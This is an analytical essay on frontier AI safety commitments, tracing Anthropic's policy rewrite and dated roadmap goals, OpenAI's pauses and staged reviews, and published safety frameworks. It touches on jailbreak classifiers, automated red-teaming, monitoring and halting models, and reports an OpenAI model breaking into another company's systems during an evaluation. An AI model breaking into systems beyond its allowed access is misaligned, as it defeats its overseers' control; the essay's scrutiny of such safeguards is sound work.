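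Karnofsky thinks that the ASL-3 requirement made Anthropic's models safer. To release a model at that level, the company had to make it resist jailbreaks seeking help with chemical and biological weapons. Researchers prioritized classifiers, separate AI models that screen requests and answers, largely because of pressure from the policy. Much of the remaining work was coordination. Engineers had to fit the classifiers into products without making the products slow or expensive, other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and partner companies had to run the same checks. Many of these people had other priorities, but a public goal backed by the leadership made the work hard to put off. Still, Karnofsky is unsure whether the work deserved so much effort.

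Karnofsky sees a more mixed result in security. Anthropic concentrated on stopping thieves from copying its models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), partly by limiting how fast data could leave its systems. He thinks this was a reasonable bet, but worries that it drew attention away from many duller security improvements.

Staff also disagreed about what the security standard required. Some thought it required protection against theft by employees with authorised access to the weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time they had. On May 14, 2025, shortly before activating the ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic amended the standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders. Previously it had excluded only highly sophisticated ones working for a foreign state. The company argued that the few employees capable of such a theft made little difference to the risk. That may be true,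 but a deadline puts less pressure on a company that can weaken the requirement shortly before it has to be met.

ASL-4 had the opposite effect. People at Anthropic generally understood it to require protection against theft by state-backed hackers, and the company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to be ready by then without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be much the same. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which described the highest of its security levels for model weights as "currently not possible".

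The urgency disappeared because no target was within reach. According to Karnofsky, staff could either gamble on long shots or improve security gradually and hope the requirements would not apply soon. The policy also created the incentive that Williams and Freund describe, to avoid declaring that a model had crossed a threshold. Karnofsky thinks the pause resulting from such a declaration would have badly damaged the company and done the public little good. He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable judgments, but he felt the pressure to avoid declaring a threshold crossed.

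The judgments were becoming harder to make. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, but acknowledged that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

Karnofsky concludes that public goals work best as forcing functions when they are ambitious, achievable and robustly beneficial:

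- The jailbreak goal turned out to be both ambitious and achievable. The ASL-3 security goal was achievable but unambitious on one reading, and ambitious but unachievable on the other.
- The ASL-4 goals were nowhere near achievable. Karnofsky compares this to running a race to break the world record, when trying to beat your own best time would make you faster.
- A robustly beneficial goal remains a good use of effort if circumstances change. Karnofsky doubts whether even the jailbreak work passes this test, since moderate protection on many topics might have been better than strong protection on a few.

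He argues that rigid promises also invite Goodhart effects. When people think a required safeguard is burdensome and achieves little, they try to satisfy its wording and lose sight of its purpose. Those who care most about safety spend their time on compliance, and others come to resent safety rules in general. The less a developer can foresee which safeguards will matter, the more likely it is to commit to the wrong ones.

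Karnofsky wanted the change, and his evidence comes from inside one company, so outsiders cannot easily check it. It also doesn't show which part of the old policy worked. The ASL-3 requirement was a public goal, and Anthropic had also said it would hold back its model if it missed the goal. Karnofsky thinks most of the push came from everyone knowing that the leadership had publicly backed the goal. If so, embarrassment and poor performance reviews may be enough to drive the new goals. But Anthropic's clearest success came when it had both a public goal and a commitment to hold back the model.

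Anthropic meant the ASL-3 safeguards to be sufficient for a model with certain abilities. Outsiders learn something different when a company meets a goal that staff picked because they could reach it. Meeting such a goal shows that the company can carry out a plan, but the model may need much stronger safeguards.

### What people relied on

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic broke important promises, though he accepts that it should not pause merely because it once said it would. He objects mainly because people had acted on what the company told them.

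When a critic complained online that the policy was unclear about when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic must not have read it. Hubinger now says he meant that the conditions were clearly written, not that they would never change. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Some said they were ready to pause if they could not keep out state-backed hackers.

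Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance, argued that Anthropic had also used the policy to recruit people worried about safety and to make the case for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to regulation. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports the new version, agreed that the policy had played some part in recruitment. He disputed the point about regulation, saying Anthropic had hoped its example would lead to laws. But he conceded that much of the 2023 text and many employees' statements had presented a "much more ironclad view" of the commitments than the company now holds, and called this poor judgement.

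The 2023 text supports the critics. Anthropic reserved the right to revise its policy, but wrote that it expected most changes to be incremental. It foresaw loosening the policy substantially only in an extreme emergency, such as reckless development by a rogue state. Readers had good reason to treat the pause as a promise in Owens's sense, one that entitled others to object if Anthropic broke it.

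Anthropic may still have been right to drop the policy. Habryka calls the old version unworkable and thinks the company was right to abandon it, but he also thinks it should answer for having made the promise. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change before it had to choose between pausing and breaking its word. He wants the company to describe its new plans as intentions. That seems fair, because a company that expects to revise its plans when they become burdensome should say so when it announces them.

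The critics also fear that flexibility makes motivated reasoning harder to challenge. Anthropic now decides for itself whether the case for releasing a model outweighs the risk, and Mowshowitz expects it to justify releases by citing its rivals' behaviour, almost regardless of the danger. Chris Painter of METR worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually, without any single moment setting off an alarm.

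Karnofsky grants that people have reason to worry about motivated reasoning. His own account of ASL-4 suggests that a rigid rule doesn't prevent it, because staff who dread a pause have a motive to conclude that a model is still below the threshold. Having outsiders decide whether a model has crossed the threshold would help more than a stricter rule. Karnofsky wants regular outside review, but Anthropic has committed to it only for extremely capable models. He says that an unreasonable reviewer could badly damage the company, and that it is hard to find qualified people without ties to Anthropic or its staff.

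### Whether capability should wait

If nobody can say whether alignment research will take two years or ten, a developer that keeps building more capable models is gambling that the research will be finished in time. People who say safety cannot be scheduled therefore have a strong reason to favor delaying more capable models until the research is done. Anthropic accepted this reasoning in 2023 and gave it up mainly because of its competitors.

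Anthropic's position on competitors changed over this period. In 2023 it wrote that a catastrophic risk from another company's model did not make the same risk from its own model acceptable. By May 2025 it had reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, reasoning that its own model would then add little risk. Mowshowitz points out that under the 2026 policy, Anthropic is willing to be the first to reach a dangerous threshold unless others have explicitly agreed to hold back. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that it would not have helped anyone for Anthropic to stop alone.

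The claim that one more dangerous model adds little risk is plausible for some dangers. For example, a terrorist who can already get help from a rival's model gains little from a second one. The claim is much weaker for models that might escape human control, because each is a separate source of danger. If a rival's model has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and Anthropic's has an independent 5% chance, releasing Anthropic's as well raises the total risk from 10% to 14.5% (1 − 0.9 × 0.95), so nearly all of Anthropic's 5% is extra risk.

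Karnofsky also argues that a pause by one company would fail as a warning. Anthropic's models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't show that the risk is low, but it can't show that it is high either. It supported a large laboratory trial, and the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. Karnofsky thinks that a company pausing on evidence like this would seem alarmist, while its rivals found it easier to raise money and hire. Critics answer that Anthropic could do more to change the political climate it complains of, for instance by publicly calling for a coordinated pause.

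OpenAI has since shown that a leading developer can pause briefly on its own. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones. It said it did so because its models had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during an evaluation, and because its next model, Astra, appeared to be close to the highest danger level for hacking. In September it paused both training and evaluation of its most capable models. OpenAI remains one of the leading developers, so a company can evidently survive pausing alone for a few weeks, but this doesn't show that it could survive a pause of several years, which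 is what Anthropic feared ASL-4 would require.

OpenAI also has a conditional policy. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for a model at the "Critical" level even while the model is under development. On September 1, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model at that level. The company resisted the temptation Karnofsky describes, and his theory suggests why. The framework requires OpenAI to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, in its own judgment, so admitting that a model had crossed the line did not commit it to something it thought impossible. The board's safety committee can also delay a release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group.

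In November OpenAI went further and published a system in which every frontier model has to wait, whatever its capability level. *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to the public, with a review before each move. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), describes the first stage. Models are trained without internet access, a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has got online, and staff can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order.

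The reviews draw on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its next use. Aviation and nuclear power have long relied on them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

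This design avoids two of Anthropic's problems. Nobody has to define dangerous levels years ahead, and staff gain nothing by arguing that a model falls just below one, since it needs a review either way. But staff still have a reason to find the safety case convincing when a competitor is about to release something. An outsider could time the 35-second halt, but here the developer uses its own judgment to decide whether a model is "safe enough". OpenAI could make the reviews more credible by publishing how many models failed and how long it held them back.

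OpenAI doesn't think one company can hold back alone for long. The industry-wide limits that Altman and Brockman called for in November would largely answer the objection about competitors, if rivals followed them. But *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news analysis, notes that the company has not specified the first threshold or what a developer must do to pass the check. Anthropic left the same two questions open for ASL-4 in 2023.

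## Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, goal by goal

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause and published a new Frontier Safety Roadmap containing eight safety goals with target dates. Karnofsky wanted the goals to be ambitious but achievable. The roadmap is the fullest public record of dated AI safety goals because Anthropic logs changes to it and archives the original wording of goals it completes or substantially alters.

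### Who sets and grades the goals

In Owens's terms, the roadmap lists announced intentions rather than promises. Anthropic grades its own progress and can change the goals, though in version 3.0 of its policy it wrote that it would "strive to avoid" making them less ambitious simply because it can't achieve them. It may still lower a goal because other work seems more important, and outsiders will often struggle to tell which reason applied.

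Anthropic redacts the public version, it says, to protect its intellectual property and keep useful details from attackers. All full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust see the full text, so thousands of people could notice if the company graded itself too generously. Williams and Freund add that staff can report possible violations of the policy anonymously, although a generous grade might not count as one.

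Anthropic can change the policy at any time, as Mowshowitz points out, and it often does. By July 8, less than five months after version 3.0, it had issued four more versions.

Several of the roadmap's goals also appear in the policy as things Anthropic will do once its models can automate, or greatly speed up, the work of top research teams. Anthropic thinks this could happen as soon as early 2027, and expects to have met most of its goals by then. So the dates seem to be based partly on when the company will need the safeguards, as Leike's were at OpenAI, and not just on how long it expects the work to take. The broadest security goal is not due until July 2027, which may be too late by Anthropic's own forecast.

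### The eight goals of February 2026

In the table, outputs include practices to keep up as well as finished pieces of work. "High" stands for "highly confident" or "high confidence".

| Goal | Kind | Stated confidence | Target date | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start one to three "moonshot" security projects | Output | High | April 1, 2026 | Started two; logged on April 2 |
| Write an internal report on data retention | Output | High | April 1, 2026 | Finished on March 29 |
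| Publish proposals for policymakers | Output | None | July 1, 2026 | Declared complete on July 8 |
| Uphold Claude's Constitution (the alignment goal) | Mostly output | High for some parts, moderate for others | October 1, 2026 | Partly done; retired on October 19 |
| Find jailbreaks at least as well as the bug bounty does | Outcome | Moderate | January 1, 2027 | Met on October 6, 2026 |
| Investigate attacks with little or no human involvement | Outcome | None in the short description | January 1, 2027 | Open |
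| Move towards monitoring all critical AI development | Output | None in the short description | January 1, 2027 | Open |
| Complete a strong majority of a list of security improvements | Output | None in the short description | July 1, 2027 | Open; two areas added on October 19 |

None of the eight goals is an input commitment. Both outcome goals concern misuse by people, where it is comparatively easy to tell whether a jailbreak worked or an investigation found the attacker. Anthropic set no dated outcome goal for alignment.

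It is too early to say whether the company's confidence levels are reliable. Anthropic met both goals of which it was highly confident overall. If "highly confident" means a 95% chance of success, it would meet both about 90% of the time (0.95²), but it would still do so 49% of the time if its true success rate on such goals were only 70%. Twenty goals would be a much better test, since a company with a 70% success rate would meet 18 or more of them only about 4% of the time. Anthropic also hasn't stated confidence levels consistently, and gave only dates for the two moonshot projects it chose in April.

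The policy goal was easy to declare complete. Anthropic had promised "a set of ambitious policy proposals" that would place heavier requirements on AI systems as the risks grew. On July 8, a week after the target date, it said that its Advanced AI Framework fulfilled the goal. It didn't set a replacement until October 19, when it added two narrower goals. The first, due on December 15, 2026, is a proposal on how governments can support independent evaluators working inside AI companies. The second, due a month later, is the proposal on the pace of AI development, or an explanation of why there isn't one.

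The December goal is easier to check than the one it replaced, because Anthropic listed what the proposal must cover: who pays the evaluators, what access they need, and how to protect their independence. As of November 24, Anthropic had logged no changes to the roadmap since October 19, so both policy goals were still open. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published the same month, outlines possible legislation on both subjects. Anthropic could decide that the essay fulfils one or both goals, as it did with the framework in July. But Amodei calls it an "early outline", which would be hard to count as a finished proposal unless it addresses all three questions.

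### Automated red-teaming, three months early

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before somebody else does. Anthropic's bug bounty pays outsiders who get past the classifiers guarding against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. The company worried that even hundreds of participants couldn't imitate a state with a large team working full time to break Anthropic's safeguards, so it set out to build a method that would at least match all the participants combined.

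Anthropic set the test in February. It would write a report on whether its own findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than those from the bounty. Although it warned that progress might be hard to predict, it had a technical approach in mind that it thought should work.

Anthropic completed the goal on October 6, 87 days before the target date. It had built an automated system and compared it with bounties held between April 20 and September 11. The comparison covered eight questions that attackers had tried to get answered, each paired with three generations of classifiers. Across these 24 pairs, the system beat the best human submission 23 times and tied once. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks or months.

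Luck is a poor explanation for this result. The 24 pairs are not independent, since a good way of asking a question may work against all three classifiers. But with results combined across the classifiers, the system beat the best human on all eight questions. If the two had been evenly matched on each question, the chance of this would be about 1 in 256.

There are better reasons for caution:

- The February goal covered chemical and biological weapons, but the published comparison covers only the biological classifiers.
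- "More substantial in aggregate" is vague, and Anthropic settled on a comparison with the best submission for each question. Suppose people find ten different jailbreaks and the system finds an eleventh that works better than any of them. The system wins, yet a company that fixed only the system's jailbreak would leave the other ten open.
- Anthropic chose the questions, ran the comparison and judged the result. In October it said it planned to publish a fuller account, which outsiders will need in order to assess how it scored the submissions.

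Even with these doubts, this is the best evidence in the roadmap that a developer can set an honest date for a research result. Anthropic acknowledged in February that it did not know whether the method would work. It gave itself 316 days and used 229.

This problem was easier than most alignment research. Anthropic had an approach to try, and it had to beat submissions from people with a financial reason to do well. An automated attacker can also try something, see whether it gets past the classifier, and try again. The problem therefore resembles the well-understood alignment failures that Chen and colleagues' AI agents learned to fix, and has little in common with finding out whether a model is hiding its intentions. Anthropic also based the target on a comparison with outsiders' later work, so it couldn't simply train its system on known answers. This limits one of the Goodhart problems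 with fixed benchmarks.

### The secure environment, postponed to September

Anthropic expects that the world's best-resourced attackers may one day target it. For its moonshot projects, it considered ideas such as continuously vetting staff in high-risk jobs and making all researchers use its models through a controlled interface instead of handling the weights directly. Anthropic was highly confident of meeting the February goal, which is not surprising because the goal was only to start one to three projects and set goals and dates for each. The projects themselves are a better test of whether research progress can be promised on a schedule.

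One project was a small imitation of Anthropic's research environment under extreme security, with isolated networks and physical controls, to find out how much such security would slow people down. The first phase, due on May 15, was an inventory of the necessary components and a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines. This was a very modest output commitment, and Anthropic had reserved the right to lower the project's priority after seeing the results.

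Ten days before the deadline, Anthropic moved it to September 30. It had decided to put "the relevant resources" into the broader list of security improvements for now, because it judged that this would do more for safety. It also said that early discussions had made it doubt that isolated networks were feasible within the next one to two years, when powerful AI might arrive.

The inventory was delayed because Anthropic chose to spend staff time on something else, not because of a scientific obstacle. Critics could say that a four-and-a-half-month delay to a list of components shows how little the date constrained the company. But there was a good case for moving the resources to another safety goal, since a long list of ordinary weaknesses may matter more to an attacker than the lack of an experimental network. Anthropic also announced the change before the deadline and gave its reasons,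 which is more than OpenAI did for its computing pledge.

In October Anthropic reported that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of the project. It had made the inventory and gone beyond the first phase by building prototype environments and running workloads in them to measure the loss of productivity. It had not concentrated on physical security, again because of other work. The update gives no figures for costs, timelines or lost productivity, although producing them was much of the project's purpose. Anthropic also reported that it now plans to run some models in isolated environments soon. This may be a narrower use than the one it doubted in May, but the work seems to have made isolation look more practical.

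The other project was a prototype for proving that a model's outputs came from a particular set of weights. An attacker who secretly altered a model could sabotage Anthropic's work or use the model for other purposes, and reliably checking where each output came from would make this much harder. Anthropic built the prototype by September 30, as scheduled, and it runs on the systems that serve Anthropic's models. Anthropic also began signing all the text its models produce internally, which has caught one rare, harmless fault.

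Anthropic now calls the technique "inference verification" instead of "provable inference" because, it says, there are several ways to get strong assurance and the old name was too narrow. That is reasonable for engineers, but "provable" also set a stricter standard, and an outside grader would have asked whether the prototype met it. Outsiders can examine at least some of the work, since the web page of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which stress-tests its models, links to a published post on the technique.

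### A report followed by no new date

Some of Anthropic's customers have "zero data retention" agreements, under which the company doesn't keep their conversations. These agreements protect sensitive information but make it harder to notice misuse, especially when an attacker spreads it over many conversations. Anthropic promised an internal report on how changes to these policies could improve its safeguards. It finished the report on March 29, three days early.

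Anthropic had also promised that within six weeks it would either publish a new goal on data retention or announce that it would not. On May 5 it decided against a new goal. The report had helped persuade the company to start a major project on retention for certain future models, and Anthropic thought other internal processes would provide enough pressure without a separate dated goal.

Anthropic kept both promises, but the public learned very little. Nobody outside the company can read the report, and once the work grew from an analysis into a major project, it no longer had a public date. An internal deadline gets staff to act just as well as a public one. But Anthropic says the roadmap is also meant to show other developers, policymakers and customers where safety practices are heading, and internal processes can't do that. Anthropic promised to publish an explanation of its thinking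 on retention, but gave no date for it.

### The alignment goal

Claude's Constitution is Anthropic's public statement of what kind of entity it wants its models to be and which principles it hopes they will follow. The alignment goal was to check more systematically that training and behaviour were in line with it. By October 1, Anthropic meant to have four practices in place:

- **Keeping the public text current.** Anthropic did this. In July, however, it reworded the deadline, which had required publication within 90 days of "relevant internal updates". The 90 days now begin when the company deploys a model trained on the new text. If Anthropic rewrote the Constitution on January 1 and deployed such a model on May 1, the deadline would move from April 1 to July 30. The company called this a clarification, but it can make the public wait much longer.
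- **Checking the training data.** Anthropic reviewed a representative sample of the data and rewards it uses after a model's initial training, looking for serious conflicts with the Constitution. The review found nothing that existing checks had missed, so the company stopped running it routinely. A later run on another sample also found nothing.
- **Assessing the models.** Anthropic did this too. Its automated assessments measure how well each model they cover follows the Constitution, and evidence from interpretability now plays an important part in its overall assessment.
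- **Attacking its own arguments.** The plan was to test the assessments thoroughly, probably by running them on models deliberately trained to be misaligned. Anthropic did some of this and published the findings in its Risk Reports, but not as extensively as it had intended.

Anthropic's confidence levels did not predict the results well. It had high confidence in the parts of its alignment assessments that didn't involve interpretability and moderate confidence in the parts that did. It then succeeded with interpretability but fell short on testing its arguments, which seems to belong mainly to the high-confidence parts. It had warned in February, however, that its earlier exercises were too limited to count as thorough.

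That shortfall matters because Anthropic relies on this kind of evidence. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, claims that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed. One supporting claim rests on experience with training processes designed to produce misaligned models, and on that evidence alone the report calls such misalignment only "somewhat unlikely". More testing might have strengthened this part of the argument or shown that it was weaker than Anthropic thought.

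Dropping the data review is easier to defend, because running a check that never finds anything is probably a waste of time. But this check may have found nothing because it was weak. The reviewers looked only for problems that Claude could detect. Even a perfect reviewer could miss rare problems by checking only a sample. If it found none in 3,000 examples, the true rate could still be about 0.1%, or 1,000 bad examples in a million. Anthropic could have planted some bad examples and counted how many the check caught before deciding it was redundant.

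Anthropic retired the goal "in its current form" on October 19, which was 18 days after the target date. It said it wanted more time to consider which goals are most effective for alignment, but did not explain why it had done less testing than planned. It also did not grade the goal as met or missed. "Partly missed" would have been fair, since two of the four practices were in place, one had lapsed after a trial, and one fell short.

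The goal's retirement is poor evidence that alignment can't be scheduled, because nothing in the goal required a discovery. With more people or computing power, Anthropic could have tested its assessments on more misaligned models by October 1, whatever the tests found. The only outcome in the text was that serious violations in real use, of a kind Claude itself could detect, should be rare or require a jailbreak. Anthropic called this a long-term goal and gave it no date.

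Anthropic has not replaced the retired alignment goal with another dated one. It still plans to publish new versions of the Constitution within 90 days of deployment, and it still expects to be doing systematic alignment audits consistently by the time AI can automate top-level research. But alignment is now the only one of the roadmap's four main areas without a target date, and Anthropic hasn't said when it will set one.

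### How much the record proves

Anthropic has closed five of the eight February goals and declared four of those five complete. That 80% success rate overstates its record, because it includes goals met early, while unmet goals don't count as failures until they are due. The red-teaming goal, for example, counted as a success three months before it could have counted as a failure. Of the four goals due by the end of November, Anthropic declared three complete, all of them promises to start projects or write documents.

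Five closed goals are too few to show much about Anthropic's general reliability. Even if they were a random sample, four successes out of five would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 28% to 99%. The goals all come from Anthropic's first year of publishing such goals, and the company chose which ones to publish, so it might have left out those it expected to miss.

The reasons for the changes are more informative than the success rate. Anthropic postponed the secure environment because it was moving resources, declined to set a date for data retention because it thought it didn't need one, and stopped the data review because the results made it look redundant. None of these decisions shows that unpredictable science made a date impossible, and the goal Anthropic met early was the one it had explicitly described as hard to predict. But its most ambitious alignment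 aim never had a date, so the roadmap has not tested the defenders' argument where it is strongest.

The record also can't show what the dates achieved. Anthropic had strong commercial reasons to improve its security and its jailbreak defences, and might have done the same work without telling anyone. Only someone inside the company could compare how quickly similar projects moved with and without public dates.

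A developer could also meet every goal and still be badly prepared. Mowshowitz objected that the steps planned for automated research were useful but did not address the central danger, that AI systems might improve themselves so quickly that people lose control. Anthropic's new policy goal on the pace of development addresses that danger more directly, but it commits Anthropic only to a proposal for governments or an explanation of why there isn't one.

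### Outside graders and guaranteed resources

Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the new policy but came to see the roadmap as one of its strengths. The old policy left its standards for future models largely undefined, but the roadmap gives concrete steps, so it is easier to judge whether the plans are realistic. They hope other developers will publish roadmaps too.

Their main reservation is that Anthropic is "grading its own homework" and also decides what to redact. Anthropic argued that it couldn't arrange broader outside review of its risk assessments because no well-established organisations existed to do it. Williams and Freund replied that Anthropic could help create such organisations by committing to work with them, which would show demand.

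Anthropic has since moved in that direction. According to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company has begun giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's, and METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Evaluators with that access could presumably read the unredacted roadmap and settle questions that the public can't, such as whether the red-teaming comparison was fair and how far the testing of alignment arguments fell short. Publishing their own grade for each goal beside the company's would add little to their work.

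Williams and Freund propose that Anthropic promise minimum staffing or investment for the roadmap's goals. They don't say how large the minimum should be or whether each goal should have its own. This is one of several promises they think would make the company meaningfully more accountable. Another would require the board to approve deploying models above a certain capability level.

Anthropic is willing to publish some figures of this kind. It announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such evaluation. This is a forecast rather than a promise, and the money is for checking the company's work, not for meeting its roadmap goals. But it shows that Anthropic can name a minimum sum for safety-related work years ahead. In *Measurements for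 understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic also gives a snapshot of how it allocates its computing power, and says it wants independent evaluators to monitor such figures. Since it measures this allocation, it can also set a minimum for safety research.

The best argument against guaranteed resources is that they could have made Anthropic's decisions worse. In May, Anthropic thought general security improvements deserved the resources more than the secure environment did, and it was probably right. If it had promised to keep ten people on the secure environment until September, it would have had to break its word or leave them on the less valuable project. If it had promised to fund the data review for two years, it would have had to pay for a check that seemed to find nothing. Williams and Freund themselves think safety frameworks must change as AI's capabilities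 and risks grow, and that the industry shouldn't settle on one approach too early.

This is a good argument against a minimum for each goal, but not against one for the roadmap as a whole. Suppose Anthropic promised 80 people across its eight goals. It could move ten from the secure environment to general security whenever it liked, but moving them to a product launch would break the promise. The company would keep the flexibility it used in May and give up only the kind that worries critics.

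However, headcount may soon be the wrong measure of effort. Anthropic's automated red-teaming system did in two days or less what had taken the bounty's participants weeks or months, and a team that relies on such systems may need more computing power rather than more staff. A minimum set in 2026 would have to cover both staff and computing power, and Anthropic would need to revise it regularly.

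A guaranteed minimum would also help outsiders understand why a goal was missed. Anthropic hasn't said how many people tested its alignment arguments or how much computing power they had. With those figures, outsiders would have a much better idea of whether the testing fell short because it was harder than expected or because too few people were doing it.

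## Fixed dates for publishing safety documents

Reporting dates are the critics' strongest example, because a developer can describe its work so far whether or not its research has succeeded. If the critics are right, a developer would miss a reporting date only if it neglected the report or changed its mind.

### The Seoul deadline

At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, which took place in Paris on February 10 and 11, 2025. A framework had to explain how the company would assess severe risks from its models, what level of risk it would consider intolerable, and what it would do if it couldn't keep a model below that level. Four more companies signed later.

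In March 2025, METR listed the frameworks that companies had published by then. Set against the signatories, the list gives this result:

| Status in March 2025 | Original 16 | Later 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Finished framework | 9 | 2 |
| Draft only | 1 | 0 |
| Nothing on the list | 6 | 2 |

Nine companies had published frameworks by the time of the summit: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and OpenAI. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had published a draft. IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, Zhipu AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi had published nothing. Among the later signatories, Magic and Nvidia had published frameworks, but 01.AI and MiniMax had not.

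Nine of the sixteen companies had a finished framework in time, a poor result for a promise to write a document. That figure overstates how well they did, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks when they signed. Of the thirteen companies that had to produce something new, six (46%) finished in time.

Unsettled science is a weak excuse for missing the deadline. A company that didn't know where to set its danger thresholds had almost nine months to publish a document saying so. Some signatories may have had little reason to publish. Inflection, for instance, had lost most of its staff to Microsoft two months before it signed. The agreement also had no penalty, and nobody had the job of deciding whether a document was good enough. A company missing from the list in March 2025 may have published later. IBM and Mistral have since signed the EU's code of practice for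 general-purpose AI, which requires a similar framework.

### xAI's own date

The draft that xAI published in February 2025 was eight pages long. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed out that it applied only to future models "not currently in development", so it didn't cover anything people were using. The draft also had little detail on how xAI would choose safeguards, which the company had agreed in Seoul to explain.

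In the draft, xAI promised a revised version within three months, or by about May 10, but it missed that date without explanation. In July the company released Grok 4, then its most capable model. The finished framework is dated August 20, 2025, 102 days after xAI's own deadline and more than six months after the Seoul deadline.

This is a clear counterexample to the critics' claim. xAI chose the date itself and needed no discovery to meet it, but missed it by more than the three months it had given itself. The date still helped outsiders, because the Midas Project could say on May 13 that xAI was late. Critics of a company that had published nothing and named no new date had no new deadline to cite.

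### Anthropic's Risk Reports

A recurring report is a harder promise because the company has to keep it repeatedly. Under its 2026 policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, describing the dangers of its models and whether the benefits justify them. The first came out in February 2026. The second appeared on August 14, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the 186-page report. That was ten days before the six-month limit, counting from February 24, when the policy took effect. The third is due by February 14, 2027.

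Each report describes the company's models as of a "coverage date", which Anthropic allows to be up to 30 days before publication. The August report covers models as of July 15, exactly 30 days earlier. If the next report comes out on the last permitted day, readers will be relying on a seven-month-old description just before then. To partly address this, the policy requires a separate analysis when Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model.

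The interval has already produced one useful correction. In the August report, Anthropic disclosed that its classifiers against biological weapons had been switched off for eleven months on one route to its models. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this affected 133 million exchanges with contractors. Anthropic had not noticed the gap when it wrote the February report, so it downgraded its earlier verdict. Its policy requires each report to discuss cases where safeguards departed from what the last one described. Without a second report, Anthropic would have had no set occasion to admit the mistake.

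Mowshowitz had doubted that the reports would be worth much. After reading the August one, he wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had been wrong, because the company was revealing a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that it didn't have to disclose. He added the condition that Anthropic was not silently leaving out the worst of it.

### Punctual reports that were wrong

METR has checked parts of both Risk Reports, and it found problems each time.

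The February report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Its main evidence was an internal survey of 16 staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the evidence did not support the claim. The sample was small, the answer options were crude, and Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, mostly because of evidence that appeared after the model's release.

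The miscount is embarrassing but matters less than the survey's small size. If 16 randomly chosen researchers had all said that the model couldn't do their job, as many as 17% of all researchers could still have disagreed, at the usual 95% level of confidence. With 15 answers, the limit is 18%.

The problem in August was more serious. Anthropic's policy sets an early-warning threshold for AI speeding up AI research. The company crosses it when it observes or expects capabilities to improve at double the previous rate and automation is plausibly largely responsible. In the public report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR had also read, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed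 this factor of 2 overall". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions and reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

The difference between 1.97 times and double the normal rate means nothing in practice. In an example from Anthropic's policy, effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year (three times from more computing power and three times from better methods). Double that rate would mean 81-fold growth, and 1.97 times the rate would mean about 76-fold. METR thought readers would have learned more from "roughly two" than from "less than two".

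In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. A companion study estimated that the rate of improvement since October 2025 was about twice the earlier rate, though that estimate is also uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's main benchmark figure as 1.9 times, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

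The sentence in the August report sounded more certain than the company was, and the company put its uncertainty in the version the public couldn't read. The sentence wasn't exactly false, because nobody could say in August whether the true figure was above or below two.

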